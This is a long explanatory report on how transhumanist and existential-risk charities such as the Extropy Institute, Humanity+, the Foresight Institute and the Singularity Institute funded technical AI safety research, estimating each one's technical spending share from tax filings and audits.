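# How transhumanist and existential-risk charities have funded technical AI safety

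## What these charities are and how their spending is measured

Technical AI safety research is mathematical, computational or experimental work on making AI systems behave as intended, or on detecting when they do not. AI companies, universities and governments now employ many of the researchers, but some of the field's first backers were charities with much wider aims. A transhumanist charity promotes the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and limited intelligence. An existential-risk charity works to prevent human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, from causes such as pandemics, nuclear war or AI. It is hard to establish how much of their money went to technical research, because US charities do not report their spending by research topic and any estimate depends on what is counted.

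Both kinds of charity grew out of the expectation that technology might produce minds more capable than any human's within decades. Transhumanists saw this as the greatest potential benefit of technology, since such a mind might cure ageing, while people worried about extinction saw it as one of the greatest dangers. Many people held both views, and they founded and funded organisations of both kinds.

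The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, lists its largest contributors on its *Transparency and Financials* page. Those who have given at least $500,000 include the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that makes grants and campaigns on AI, and has sat on its board from the start. Buterin is that charity's largest donor "by far", according to its *Finances* page.

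Sometimes the overlap is within a single organisation. The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 with a focus on nanotechnology, also works on longevity, brain-computer interfaces and AI. Its *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) show $1.42 million that donors had reserved for AI safety at the end of 2024, and a $2.03 million endowment for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a mind into software.

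### The boundary of technical research

Researchers disagree about what counts as "AI safety." *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a broad definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, even research without experiments. This definition is a poor rule for counting spending, though it may describe the field well, because it would include both an essay on the harms of chatbots and a laboratory experiment.

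*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It covers technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out policy research. The document came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, and its contributors included staff of two of these charities, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute.

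Formal verification and mechanistic interpretability clearly count as technical AI safety. In formal verification, a researcher states a property that a system must have and proves mathematically that the system has it. In mechanistic interpretability, a researcher examines the internal workings of a trained model to find out why it behaves as it does. Four other kinds of work are less clear, and this report must decide whether to count them.

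Forecasting is the hardest to classify. Song and colleagues put forecasts of AI's abilities and effects under risk assessment, which is part of technical safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of people working in the field, lists the forecasting group Epoch AI twice, with five full-time staff among the technical organisations and twenty among the non-technical ones. This report does not count forecasting as technical safety, because predicting when machines will reach some level does not change how any system behaves or detect misbehaviour in one. Tests on an actual model do count, so a charity that pays people to look for faults in one is funding technical research. Song and colleagues mention one such fault, discovered only after release, in a system that gave bomb-making instructions whenever the request came in Morse code.

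Decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose between actions, counts as technical work when its purpose is to specify how an AI system should reason, even if nobody runs any code. General philosophy of rational choice does not count. This rule is generous, and it matters most for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent years on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* likewise lists the institute as technical until 2024 and as an advocacy group from then on. The technical share measures only what the money paid for. It does not measure whether the work made any AI system safer, and some critics, who may be right, doubt that this mathematics did.

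Technical governance means technical work that serves policy, such as methods for verifying an international agreement on AI chips. Although it can take as much engineering skill as interpretability does, it is listed separately from technical AI safety research.

A fellowship stipend counts as technical spending if the records show that the fellow did technical research. If a charity reports just "fellowships", its stipends count only as possible research. Courses, retreats and career advice count as movement-building, spending meant to win supporters, donors and future researchers. These rules are stricter than those in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts all of MATS, a training programme for new researchers, as technical.

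### What a tax return and an audit can tell a reader

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of document. One is Form 990, a public return that most US tax-exempt charities file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025), a charity with receipts below $200,000 and assets below $500,000 can generally file a shorter form, and one that normally takes in $50,000 or less need only send an electronic notice. There may therefore be almost no public financial record of a volunteer-run transhumanist society.

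The statement of functional expenses matters most here of all the parts of the full return. It is a grid with a row for each type of cost, such as salaries, rent, travel, conferences and grants, and columns that divide those costs by purpose into programme services, management and fundraising. Nonprofit Quarterly has complained that the grid "crudely" sorts up to 26 kinds of cost into just three purposes, and that donors and journalists use it to look for overhead.

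Research money is hard to trace because none of the three purposes is research. Programme services cover whatever furthers the charity's mission, including laboratories, conferences and magazines. Lobbying also counts if it bears directly on the mission. A charity could therefore put 95% of its spending into programmes and do no research.

Salaries obscure research spending the most, because research spending is mostly salaries. The IRS gives the example of an employee who spends 40% of their time on fundraising and 60% on managing programmes, whose salary the charity must split between those two columns in the same proportion. But the grid doesn't separate kinds of programme work, so the salaries of a mathematician who proves theorems and a colleague who writes blog posts go in the same cell. Scholarships, fellowships, stipends and research grants to people in the US are also combined in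 a single row.

According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, charities must leave volunteer time out of their reported revenue, so unpaid research has no dollar value in their returns. This could hide a fair amount of the work done at young organisations that relied on volunteers.

Two other parts of the return are of some help. Every charity that files the full form must describe its three largest programmes, and most must give the cost of each. Any that gives more than $5,000 to a US organisation must also complete a separate schedule of grants.

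The second kind of document is the audited financial statement. The IRS does not require an audit with the Form 990, and many charities went without one when they were small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has posted tax returns going back to 2000 but full audits only from 2016, with a less thorough accountant's review for each of the four years before that. Older audits also tend to contain less detail about costs. Before a 2016 accounting change, most charities had to show costs by purpose but did not have to show them by type, according to KPMG. They must now show both in one place, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

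An audit gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Auditors check evidence for a sample of the figures, but they do not assess whether an employee's work was safety research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 report total spending of $7.66 million, of which the institute classed $1.76 million as research and $3.80 million as outreach. Managers divided the salaries using estimates of staff time. Research therefore made up 23% of spending, which is the highest the technical share could have been if the outreach budget contained no research. The technical share could be much lower, because the accounts list $1.28 million of research salaries without separating, for example, mathematics from technical governance.

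### The technical share and the counting rules

The technical share is a charity's spending on technical AI safety research (R) divided by its total spending in the same year (E). Because the records are vague, R has two parts: spending that is clearly technical research, and spending that might be.

Lower bound = clear research ÷ E

Upper bound = (clear research + possible research) ÷ E

Management and fundraising costs count toward E but not R, so even a charity that did only research would score a little under 100%.

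The gap between the bounds can be wide. In 2024 the Foresight Institute recorded $1.48 million of programme spending on a single line called "AI Safety Program", out of total expenses of $3.75 million. The notes to the accounts do not break that line down, so based on the accounts alone, it could add between 0 and 40 percentage points to the technical share. Lists of grants and project reports can narrow such a range, but seldom to a single number.

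Three rules deal with money that would otherwise distort E or enter a total twice.

**This report gives conference spending both before and after subtracting event income.** On a Form 990, a charity counts the full cost of a conference as an expense and ticket sales as revenue. (For events held to raise money, such as gala dinners, it instead subtracts the direct costs from the event's revenue and leaves them out of total expenses.) In 2024 the Foresight Institute spent $610,730 on events and took in $580,641 from them. Events were therefore 16% of its spending at gross cost, but they used only about $30,000 of its other funds, equal to less than 1% of its spending. Event income may include sponsorship as well as tickets, and event costs exclude organisers' salaries. Gross cost is a better guide to what a charity did, while net cost better reflects what its donors paid for. The main technical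 share uses gross cost to match the filings.

**This report counts regranted money once, at the final recipient.** Regranting means passing donated money on to another organisation. If one charity gives $1 million to a second, which gives it to a university laboratory, adding up all three organisations' spending would turn $1 million of gifts into $3 million. This report counts only the laboratory's spending. For a charity that regrants, the technical share therefore covers only what the charity spent itself, and the report lists its grants separately, by what the recipients did with them. Stipends to individuals count as spending by the charity that pays them, since no other organisation will report them.

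Grants can far exceed a charity's other spending. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list $26.7 million of grants, out of $46.2 million of spending, on one line without naming the recipients. In 2022 the institute reported $372.7 million of grants and $5.1 million of other programme spending. If those grants were included, the technical share for 2022 would depend almost entirely on how one classified them.

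**Transfers between related organisations do not count.** Charities often share directors or staff with other charities. Each must generally file its own Form 990 and declare these connections on a separate schedule. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute received $45.2 million, nearly all its income, from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. Adding the foundation's grants to the institute's spending would count that money twice. The money counts when one of the related organisations spends it or gives it to an unrelated recipient.

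### An invented example

The following charity is invented, as are all its figures. It spends $1 million in a year.

| Spending (invented) | Amount | Technical research? |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries of staff who publish interpretability papers | $150,000 | Clearly |
| Other "research" salaries, topics unstated | $100,000 | Possibly |
| Fellowship stipends, topics unstated | $50,000 | Possibly |
| Grant to a university laboratory for formal verification | $150,000 | Clearly, but regranted |
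| Annual conference, with ticket income of $200,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Transfer to a sister organisation with the same directors | $100,000 | Not counted here |
| Management and fundraising | $150,000 | No |

Before any rule applies, clear research totals $300,000 and possible research another $150,000, so the technical share is 30% to 45%. Each row of the next table applies one more rule and keeps the changes from the rows above it.

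| Rule applied (invented figures) | Total spending (E) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | 30% | 45% |
| Count the regrant at the laboratory | $850,000 | 18% | 35% |
| Exclude the transfer to the sister organisation | $750,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Subtract ticket income from the conference | $550,000 | 27% | 55% |

The main figure for this charity is 20% to 40% of $750,000. The regranting rule lowers this figure the most, because it counts the $150,000 grant as the laboratory's spending. A fair description of the charity would mention the grant next to the share. Subtracting the ticket income raises both bounds without any more money going to research, so a share that rises from one year to the next may only mean that the conference sold more tickets.

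The range exists entirely because $150,000 went to salaries and stipends with no stated topic, so no counting rule can narrow it. Only a staff list, a set of publications or a candid annual report could show what work that money funded.

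## Humanity+, the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute

The first transhumanist organisations had little money and spent most of it spreading ideas through magazines, email lists, conferences and local groups. Two of them, the Extropy Institute and the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), seem never to have employed an AI safety researcher. The Foresight Institute, which shared many of their speakers and supporters, ran for more than thirty years without an AI safety programme before it began making grants labelled as AI safety.

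### The Extropy Institute

In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students, made 50 photocopies of a magazine called *Extropy* and gave them to anyone who would take one. "Extropy" was their word for a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity to grow. The magazine led to the Extropy Institute, which More (2001) recalled in *Re: Re-crafting the extropian image* as having started with "practically zero money". The institute's own documents are inconsistent about whether it was founded in 1990 or 1992.

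The Extropy Institute's original goals did not require it to fund research. *Next Steps*, the 2006 letter announcing the institute's closure, lists three: to develop a philosophy of transhumanism, to encourage debate about improving the human condition, and to build a culture of activists who would bring these ideas to the public.

No Form 990 or set of accounts for the institute is readily available, so its budget isn't known for any year, but messages to members give a rough idea. In July 1998 a member asked on the institute's email list whether it had elections, bylaws or finance reports. Greg Burch, a director, replied in *Re: ExI Information?* (1998) that it kept proper records but paid nobody a salary. He said there would be no conference that year because More hadn't had time to organise one.

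The Extropy Institute's finances were no better at the end of 1999. In *Extropy Institute needs you!*, More (1999) told the list that almost 1,000 people had signed up for free electronic membership, but that the institute had fewer paying members than three years earlier and was paying substantial interest on old debts. Regular membership cost $55 a year, so if every free member had paid, the institute would have raised about $55,000, roughly enough to employ one researcher with nothing left for other expenses.

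The Extropy Institute spent what money it had on its magazine and conferences. *Extropy* ran to 17 printed issues before moving to the web in 1997 to save money. The move may also have reduced the institute's income, since More noted in 2001 that paid membership had peaked while the magazine was in print. The institute held five "Extro" conferences between 1994 and 2001. According to More (1997), in *Extropy Institute: New Mission Statement and Information*, 165 people came to the third. Local groups were mostly regional email lists, which cost very little.

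AI was a regular subject at these events. The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists a 1997 panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or suddenly, and a 2001 panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". One of the 2001 panellists was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped to found the Singularity Institute the year before. In a September post, *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) had asked the Extropy list how the Extropy and Foresight institutes started and where their early funders came from. By 2001 the Singularity Institute was sponsoring the Extro conference, so in that case, at least, money went from an AI safety charity to a transhumanist one.

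The messages and conference programmes mention no research grants or paid researchers. The Extropy Institute closed in May 2006, saying its mission was "essentially completed". A former board member, in a report on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, also mentioned "little financial support". Both explanations are plausible. An organisation that exists to publicise an idea can reasonably close once the idea is well known, and this one had no staff or laboratory to maintain.

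### From the World Transhumanist Association to Humanity+

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 as an international body for the movement. Bostrom, who later became well known for work on existential risk, was its chair in January 2002, when Yudkowsky was also on the board (Hughes, 2002, *WTA Officers and Membership*). Both men would do much to create the field of AI safety, but the association still had almost nothing to spend on research.

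At the end of 2006 the association had just over 100 paying members and a budget of less than $20,000 a year, according to the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco, who found these figures "very, very frustrating". In *Considerations on the development of the transhumanist movement*, Prisco (2006) compared the association with the Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of human genetic engineering that had almost $1 million a year and ten paid staff.

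This rivalry affected what the association did with new money, since publicity is a more sensible way to counter a lobby group than research grants. The association's first fundraising drive, in December 2007, offered to match up to $25,000 of members' donations. Clement (2007), the executive director, said in *World Transhumanist Association $25,000 Matching Grant* that the money would pay for a digital magazine, a redesigned website and logo, and a trial event for students at a top university. Clement called these projects necessary for survival against "a well-funded, organized, and vocal opposition".

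The magazine *h+* appeared in October 2008, around the time the association took the name Humanity+. In a notice, Humanity+ (2008) announced plans for 2009 that included a new website, a revised Transhumanist Declaration, fundraising, and more chapters and student groups, but no research. Since then the charity has run conferences and online classes. Its online summit in July 2020 had 3,500 viewers, according to GiveRadar's *Humanity Plus Inc*.

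Tax data in ProPublica's *Humanity Plus Inc* show how much its budget has varied. The charity's financial year ends in June.

| Year to June | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $297,491 | $196,237 |
| 2019 | $435,114 | $444,272 |
| 2021 | $27,492 | $61,194 |
| 2023 | $292,831 | $292,164 |
| 2024 | $35,907 | $48,433 |
| 2025 | $263,171 | $268,773 |

Large grants probably explain these swings. Salaries don't, because almost everyone at Humanity+ works unpaid. Cause IQ's *Humanity Plus*, a compilation of the charity's filings, records a $212,190 grant from the Hopewell Fund, and the charity's programme description mentions a coding school and a mobile classroom in Ethiopia. Imperigo, another compiler, labels two grants to Humanity+, totalling $412,189, as international development. In the year to June 2024, which had no large grant, membership dues were $10,699, or 30% of revenue.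 None of these summaries separates spending on conferences, the magazine and the chapters, so the share spent on each is unknown.

Humanity+ has paid for AI research at least once. Cause IQ records a grant of $99,418 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for "Artificial Intelligence Research". That is more than a fifth of what Humanity+ spent in any year in the table. The money probably came from a $100,000 gift in 2018 from Gratitude America, a foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, though the only evidence is that the two sums are similar. Humanity+ later said that it had not known of Epstein's crimes when it accepted the gift, which was for AI research and development, the ethical use of AI, and public awareness of its benefits.

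Probably none of this was safety research. Ben Goertzel, who chairs Humanity+, works on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of task. This is a different project from making AGI safe. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he acknowledged receiving "a modest amount of AGI research funding" from Epstein's foundations through various organisations. Even if the MIT work did concern safety, it would count as MIT's under the counting rules. Humanity+'s own technical share is therefore zero or close to it in every year with a public record.

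### The Foresight Institute: from nanotechnology to AI

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for machines that could build objects atom by atom. Drexler, an engineer, had argued in *Engines of Creation* that such machines would one day exist, and that they could cure diseases and also produce terrible weapons. The institute held technical conferences, and since 1993 it has awarded the Feynman Prizes for advances in nanotechnology. These prizes reward research that somebody else has already paid for, so a charity with a small budget can offer them.

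The Foresight Institute spent only $131,233 in 2010 and $402,505 in 2020, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*. In 2015, executive pay was 37% of its spending. Spending passed $1 million in 2021 and reached $3.75 million in 2024. Contributions grew faster, from $476,080 in 2020 to $8.0 million in 2024.

Foresight moved into AI safety through computer security. It had long attracted people working on security and cryptography, including Mark Miller, who gave a talk called "Computer Security as the Future of Law" at the 1997 Extro conference. From 2020 Foresight focused its workshops more on how those fields could help AI safety, according to Manifund's *Increasing the funding distributed by Foresight Institute's AI safety grants*, an appeal for donations. Allison Duettmann, now the chief executive, wrote a book with Miller and Peterson on secure cooperation among many powerful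 parties, and then set up a computer security prize and the AI safety grants.

### The AI safety grants

Foresight launched its AI safety grants around 2023. It announced that it had "received funding to support projects in three AI safety areas", and it expected to give $1 million to $1.2 million a year. It chose areas that it thought other funders were neglecting.

The most unusual area was neurotechnology, which includes brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, and whole brain emulation might produce a digital mind with human values. Researchers make a cheaper "lo-fi" emulation by training a model on a person's behaviour and brain recordings instead of scanning the brain in full detail. Proponents hope such minds would be easier to understand and align than an AGI.

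A second area was security and cryptography for AI systems. The third covered the use of simulations and game theory to find conditions under which many powerful AIs would cooperate with people and not collude against them. In November 2024 Foresight added a fourth area, automating research and forecasting, which it explained in *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*.

As the scope grew, the planned budget rose to between $1.5 million and $2 million a year in November 2024. Two months later, Foresight's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gave a range of $4.5 million to $5.5 million. That was more than the institute had spent in total in 2024, though it had ended that year with a surplus of $5.6 million.

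Individuals, teams and organisations can apply to Foresight online. Foresight at first took applications at any time, but by mid-2025 it had quarterly deadlines. According to its 2025 call for proposals, it set "a much higher bar" for projects within its funding areas but outside the specific work it had listed, and it did not consider projects outside those areas. Grants ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*. These terms suit independent researchers and small teams, for whom $10,000 can matter.

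For 2026, Foresight's programme offered smaller grants of $10,000 to $100,000, with office space and computing at new hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, according to a listing on Granted AI. The programme, renamed "AI for Science & Safety Nodes", now also accepts projects on longevity and on AI for science in general, so counting all of its grants from 2026 onwards as AI safety spending would overstate the total.

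### How much of Foresight's budget is technical AI safety

The programme's "AI safety" label already covered more than technical AI safety research before 2026. Foresight's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) contrasts the programme with the "many funders" who focus on aligning AI systems, and says the programme emphasises strengthening human capabilities, automating research and securing cooperation. Simulations that test how AI agents behave towards each other fit this report's definition of technical AI safety research, as does some of the security work, such as formal verification. Forecasting platforms and brain-computer interfaces that help people think faster do not fit it. Brain emulation is arguable, and I would count it only as possible technical AI safety research, since most of the work is neuroscience.

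The $1.48 million AI safety line in Foresight's 2024 accounts may include grants to other organisations. Grantable's *The Foresight Institute*, which compiles data from tax filings, lists 11 grants in 2024 worth $779,000 across all of the institute's fields. If these went to other organisations, the regranting rule excludes them from Foresight's own spending, and the figure for its own AI safety spending depends on how many of them came out of the AI safety line.

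| Treatment of the $779,000 in grants, 2024 | Total spending | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in Foresight's spending | $3.75 million | 0% | 39% |
| Remove it, if all of it was for AI safety | $2.97 million | 0% | 24% |
| Remove it, if none of it was for AI safety | $2.97 million | 0% | 50% |

The strict answer is therefore 0% to 50%, which is too wide to be very useful. The true figure is surely above zero, because Foresight was inviting proposals on security and simulations all year, and below 50%, because 50% would require every dollar of the programme to have funded technical research and every listed grant to have gone to some other field.

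For most of 2024 the programme had three areas. If each received an equal share of the $1.48 million, which is only an assumption, security and simulations together received about $990,000. That would mean 26% of Foresight's 2024 spending, including grants, went to work that a strict reader might accept as technical AI safety. A list of the year's grants with amounts and topics would show the actual share.

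Announcements can also be a poor guide to what a charity actually gives. Foresight had planned to give at least $1 million a year for AI safety alone, but the 11 grants total less than that. Stipends to individuals and grants to foreign recipients, which charities report separately, may make up the difference.

### Why the three organisations spent so differently

Part of the answer is that the Extropy Institute and Humanity+ were membership associations, while Foresight became a grantmaker. Membership associations collect small sums from many people and owe them something in return. In 1997 the Extropy Institute's $95 membership included a quarterly newsletter, conference discounts, party invitations and, on renewal, a T-shirt, mug or mousepad. Paying members of Humanity+ also elected its board. Grantmakers fund outside applicants with large sums from a few donors, who don't expect member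 benefits. Foresight isn't purely a grantmaker, since it still earns income from events.

Associations that promote an idea also struggle to raise money from members, because the more widely they share their material, the less reason people have to pay for it. Max More said the Extropy Institute's finances were weak because it had made its information and forums available "as easily to non-members as to members".

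This doesn't explain why one charity became a grantmaker and the others did not. Budget size clearly matters for the smallest charities, since an institute that could not pay its own president could not have funded a laboratory, but it explains little about the larger ones. Foresight began to turn its workshops towards AI safety in 2020, when it spent less than Humanity+ had spent in the year to June 2019. Its budget grew large afterwards.

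Transhumanism also had enough donors, with enough money, to fund research. By the end of 2006, according to Prisco, Aubrey de Grey's life-extension projects had attracted $8 million, at least 400 times the annual budget of the World Transhumanist Association. The money was for the Methuselah Foundation's Mprize, for scientists who make mice live longer, and for SENS, a programme of laboratory research on repairing the damage ageing does to the body. Some of the $8 million was prize money, so not all of it had reached a laboratory. But these donors belonged to the same small transhumanist community. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End*, a 2006 tribute to the Extropy Institute, linked the institute to almost everyone of note in the life-extension movement.

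Prisco credited de Grey's success to well-defined projects with measurable results. I think that is right, but it also helped that biologists already knew how to study ageing, so donors could pay for more of their work. Several leading biologists of ageing, including Cynthia Kenyon and Judith Campisi, had spoken at the 1999 Extro conference. AI safety at the time had a panel discussion and one very young charity, and nobody could say what a good result would look like.

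The organisations' missions explain their funding of AI safety better than the size of their budgets does. All three had aims broad enough to include AI safety, but transhumanists who sought money for AI usually wanted to build it. Prisco's list of projects that deserved better funding included "first steps towards conscious artificial intelligence" and early research on uploading minds, but did not mention safety. The introduction to the 2001 Extro conference acknowledged that AI had dangers, but also placed the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted limits on dangerous research, among the "voices of reaction". People who were busy defending technology from its critics were unlikely to make its dangers their first priority for funding.

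The Lifeboat Foundation has aimed to prevent extinction since the early 2000s, but its visible output is mainly essays, reports and the work of volunteer advisers. Public accounts are hard to find, and there is no sign of a substantial research budget.

Donor restrictions are the explanation that best fits the record. Foresight started its programme when a donor gave it money for that purpose, and at the end of 2024 it still held money that donors had reserved for AI safety. Humanity+ similarly supported AI research, on a smaller scale, after a donor gave money for it. Its largest recorded grants carry labels such as international development, which is consistent with its work in Ethiopia. If a donor had offered Humanity+ $1 million for safety grants in 2019, it might well have become a grantmaker too.

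The main objection is that charities help choose the restrictions on their funding. Foresight sought this money after spending several years building a network of security researchers who could use it. Its donors decided when the programme started and how large it was, but they were responding to a proposal from Foresight, and Humanity+ seems never to have made a similar one.

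## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012

Unlike the Extropy Institute and Humanity+, the Singularity Institute was about AI from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it in July 2000. Until 2006 its tax returns gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Friendly AI was the institute's name for a superhuman AI whose goals are compatible with human welfare. But most of its money went on other things. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the institute said that it had "largely focused on movement-building" for 12 years. (MIRI is its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

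### Research grants and the first large donors

The research grants in the institute's early tax filings went to Yudkowsky. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a review of those filings by an outsider who was deciding whether to donate, found that he received grants for AI research from 2002 to 2005 and a salary from 2006. The sums were small, since the institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004.

The institute was trying to build an AI and make it safe at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this early work was safety research. *Creating Friendly AI*, which it published in 2001, fits the definition of technical AI safety research because it was about how to keep a self-improving AI friendly. The same year, the institute began developing Flare, a programming language for AI. This work falls outside the definition, since a new language would not by itself make an AI behave as intended.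 The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, after Yudkowsky decided it was the wrong problem to work on.

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told supporters in April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned plans for a book on rationality that might attract talent. The Singularity Institute also sponsored the Extropy Institute's conference in 2001 and the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005.

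The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The institute could now have paid several researchers, but it mostly used the extra money to run events and programmes.

The institute also lost $118,803 to theft by a contractor in 2009, according to its tax return for that year. The loss was 19% of the year's gross receipts of $631,794 and more than Yudkowsky's salary. The institute pressed criminal charges, but by the spring of 2011 it had recovered little of the money, according to a comment on *SIAI Fundraising*, an early draft of the examination. Another commenter said that board members could now check the bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings.

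### The Singularity Summit

The institute started the Singularity Summit with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2006, at Stanford University. It was an annual two-day conference with about 25 speakers, on subjects including AI, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. By 2011 the main event, in New York, drew more than 900 people, and there was a smaller one in Salt Lake City.

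The 2007 Summit cost $101,577 and was free to attend. In 2008 the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors, and income then roughly kept pace with rising costs. *SIAI—An Examination* reports that the 2010 Summit made a surplus. Programme income had grown by then, according to the institute's tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. In the filings up to 2009, all of that income came from the Summit, and most of it probably did afterwards.

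| Year | Donations | Programme income | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |

A conference that pays for itself takes no donations away from research, but it does take staff time. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, organised the Summit, and in December 2011 she and the new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, were "working hard to expand the Singularity Summit brand", according to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011). Willey earned about $50,000 a year. If she spent half her time on the Summit, which is only a guess, that time cost the institute about $25,000, more than it paid any of its visiting researchers in cash.

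The Summit also tied up money for part of the year. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) proposed using lines of credit to handle "recurring cash-flow pinches", which it attributed to expenses such as payroll and renting event spaces.

The Summit may have brought in donations. The institute raised over $300,000 around the 2011 event, about a third each from ticket sales, Jaan Tallinn, and people who gave during the Summit or just after it. It is unclear how much of this the Summit caused. Tallinn was already a donor by February 2011, and other supporters may have given money they would otherwise have given at the end of the year.

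### Less Wrong and the Visiting Fellows

In 2009 the institute launched Less Wrong, a website for essays and discussion about rationality, where Yudkowsky finished a long series of posts known as the Sequences. The institute's tax return for that year listed the Summit, the Visiting Fellows programme and these posts as its three main accomplishments, and put the cost of the posts at $83,934. A reader took this for a bonus, but Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *SIAI Fundraising* that there had been no bonus and that the institute must have recorded his ordinary salary as payment for the Sequences. If so, the return counted a year's pay for the institute's best-known researcher as the cost of essays on human reasoning.

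Less Wrong was partly a research forum, though. Its users helped develop decision theory, and the institute's 2011 plan named this as a model for solving other problems together. Most of these users were unpaid, as were the institute's "research associates", of whom it had seven by the end of 2011. The institute's spending doesn't reflect this unpaid work.

The Visiting Fellows programme, which also began in 2009, brought in graduate and undergraduate students for a few months at a time. *SIAI—An Examination* lists ten papers and talks that the institute's staff and visitors produced that year. Judging by the titles, the only plainly mathematical one was Peter de Blanc's paper on when an idealised AI's expected utility converges to a definite number. Two papers on machine ethics might count as technical, depending on how formal they were. Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research,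 gave a talk on ways to build beneficial AI. The rest were about forecasting, arms control, cognitive biases and similar subjects.

### The budget in early 2011

The best record of how the institute spent its money comes from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme. Karnofsky's published notes give most people's pay and what each of them was doing. Murray put total costs at around $500,000 a year. Karnofsky was not convinced that the institute had the right team or approach.

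| Person | Yearly pay | Work at the time | Technical safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 | Two books on rationality, and making contacts for a future Friendly AI team | No |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 | Planning expert panels on subjects such as nutrition | No |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 | Operations | No |
| Anna Salamon | $36,000 | Getting the institute's ideas into academic journals | Possibly |
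| Carl Shulman | Not given | The same | Possibly |
| Peter de Blanc | $18,000, room and board | A conference paper and demonstrations | Probably |
| Steve Rayhawk | $18,000, room and board | A position paper and demonstrations | Possibly |
| Jasen Murray | $18,000, room and board | Running the fellows programme | No |
| Other fellows | Room and board | Several topics, some of them technical | Partly |

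The four salaries come to $226,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year, and seems to have included de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray. That leaves about $94,000 for everything else.

The technical share was less than 36%. That figure, $180,000 out of $500,000, counts the whole fellows programme as technical research, but part of the money supported Murray, who was managing the programme, and the fellows worked on a mixture of subjects. They were trying to model "friendliness" and to formalise updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of the best act in each situation. Both of these count as technical research, unlike the fellows' work on intelligence augmentation and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of alien civilisations.

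On a strict reading, only de Blanc's stipend is likely to have paid for technical research, a share of about 4%. Including Rayhawk's stipend would raise the share to 7%. Room and board would add to both figures, but the notes don't list the cost per person.

Salaries can change the result substantially, because every $5,000 counted adds one percentage point. Counting a quarter of Yudkowsky's salary adds 4 points, and half adds 8. There is little reason to count any of it for early 2011, since the institute said in its August 2011 plan that he would finish his books and then "return to Friendly AI research". There is more reason to count some of it for 2010, when he published *Timeless Decision Theory*.

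The $500,000 total is probably too low for a comparison with other charities. The institute reported spending $644,669 in 2010 on its tax return. Subtracting that year's programme income leaves $485,778, which is close to Murray's figure, so he may have left out the Summit because its income covered its costs. The next table gives each share both ways. The last column follows the main counting rule, which includes the full cost of conferences, but it compares pay from early 2011 with spending in 2010.

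| What counts as technical research | Amount | Share of $500,000 | Share of $644,669 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's stipend | $18,000 | 4% | 3% |
| De Blanc's and Rayhawk's stipends | $36,000 | 7% | 6% |
| Half of the fellows programme | $90,000 | 18% | 14% |
| The whole fellows programme | $180,000 | 36% | 28% |
| The whole programme and half of Yudkowsky's salary | $220,000 | 44% | 34% |

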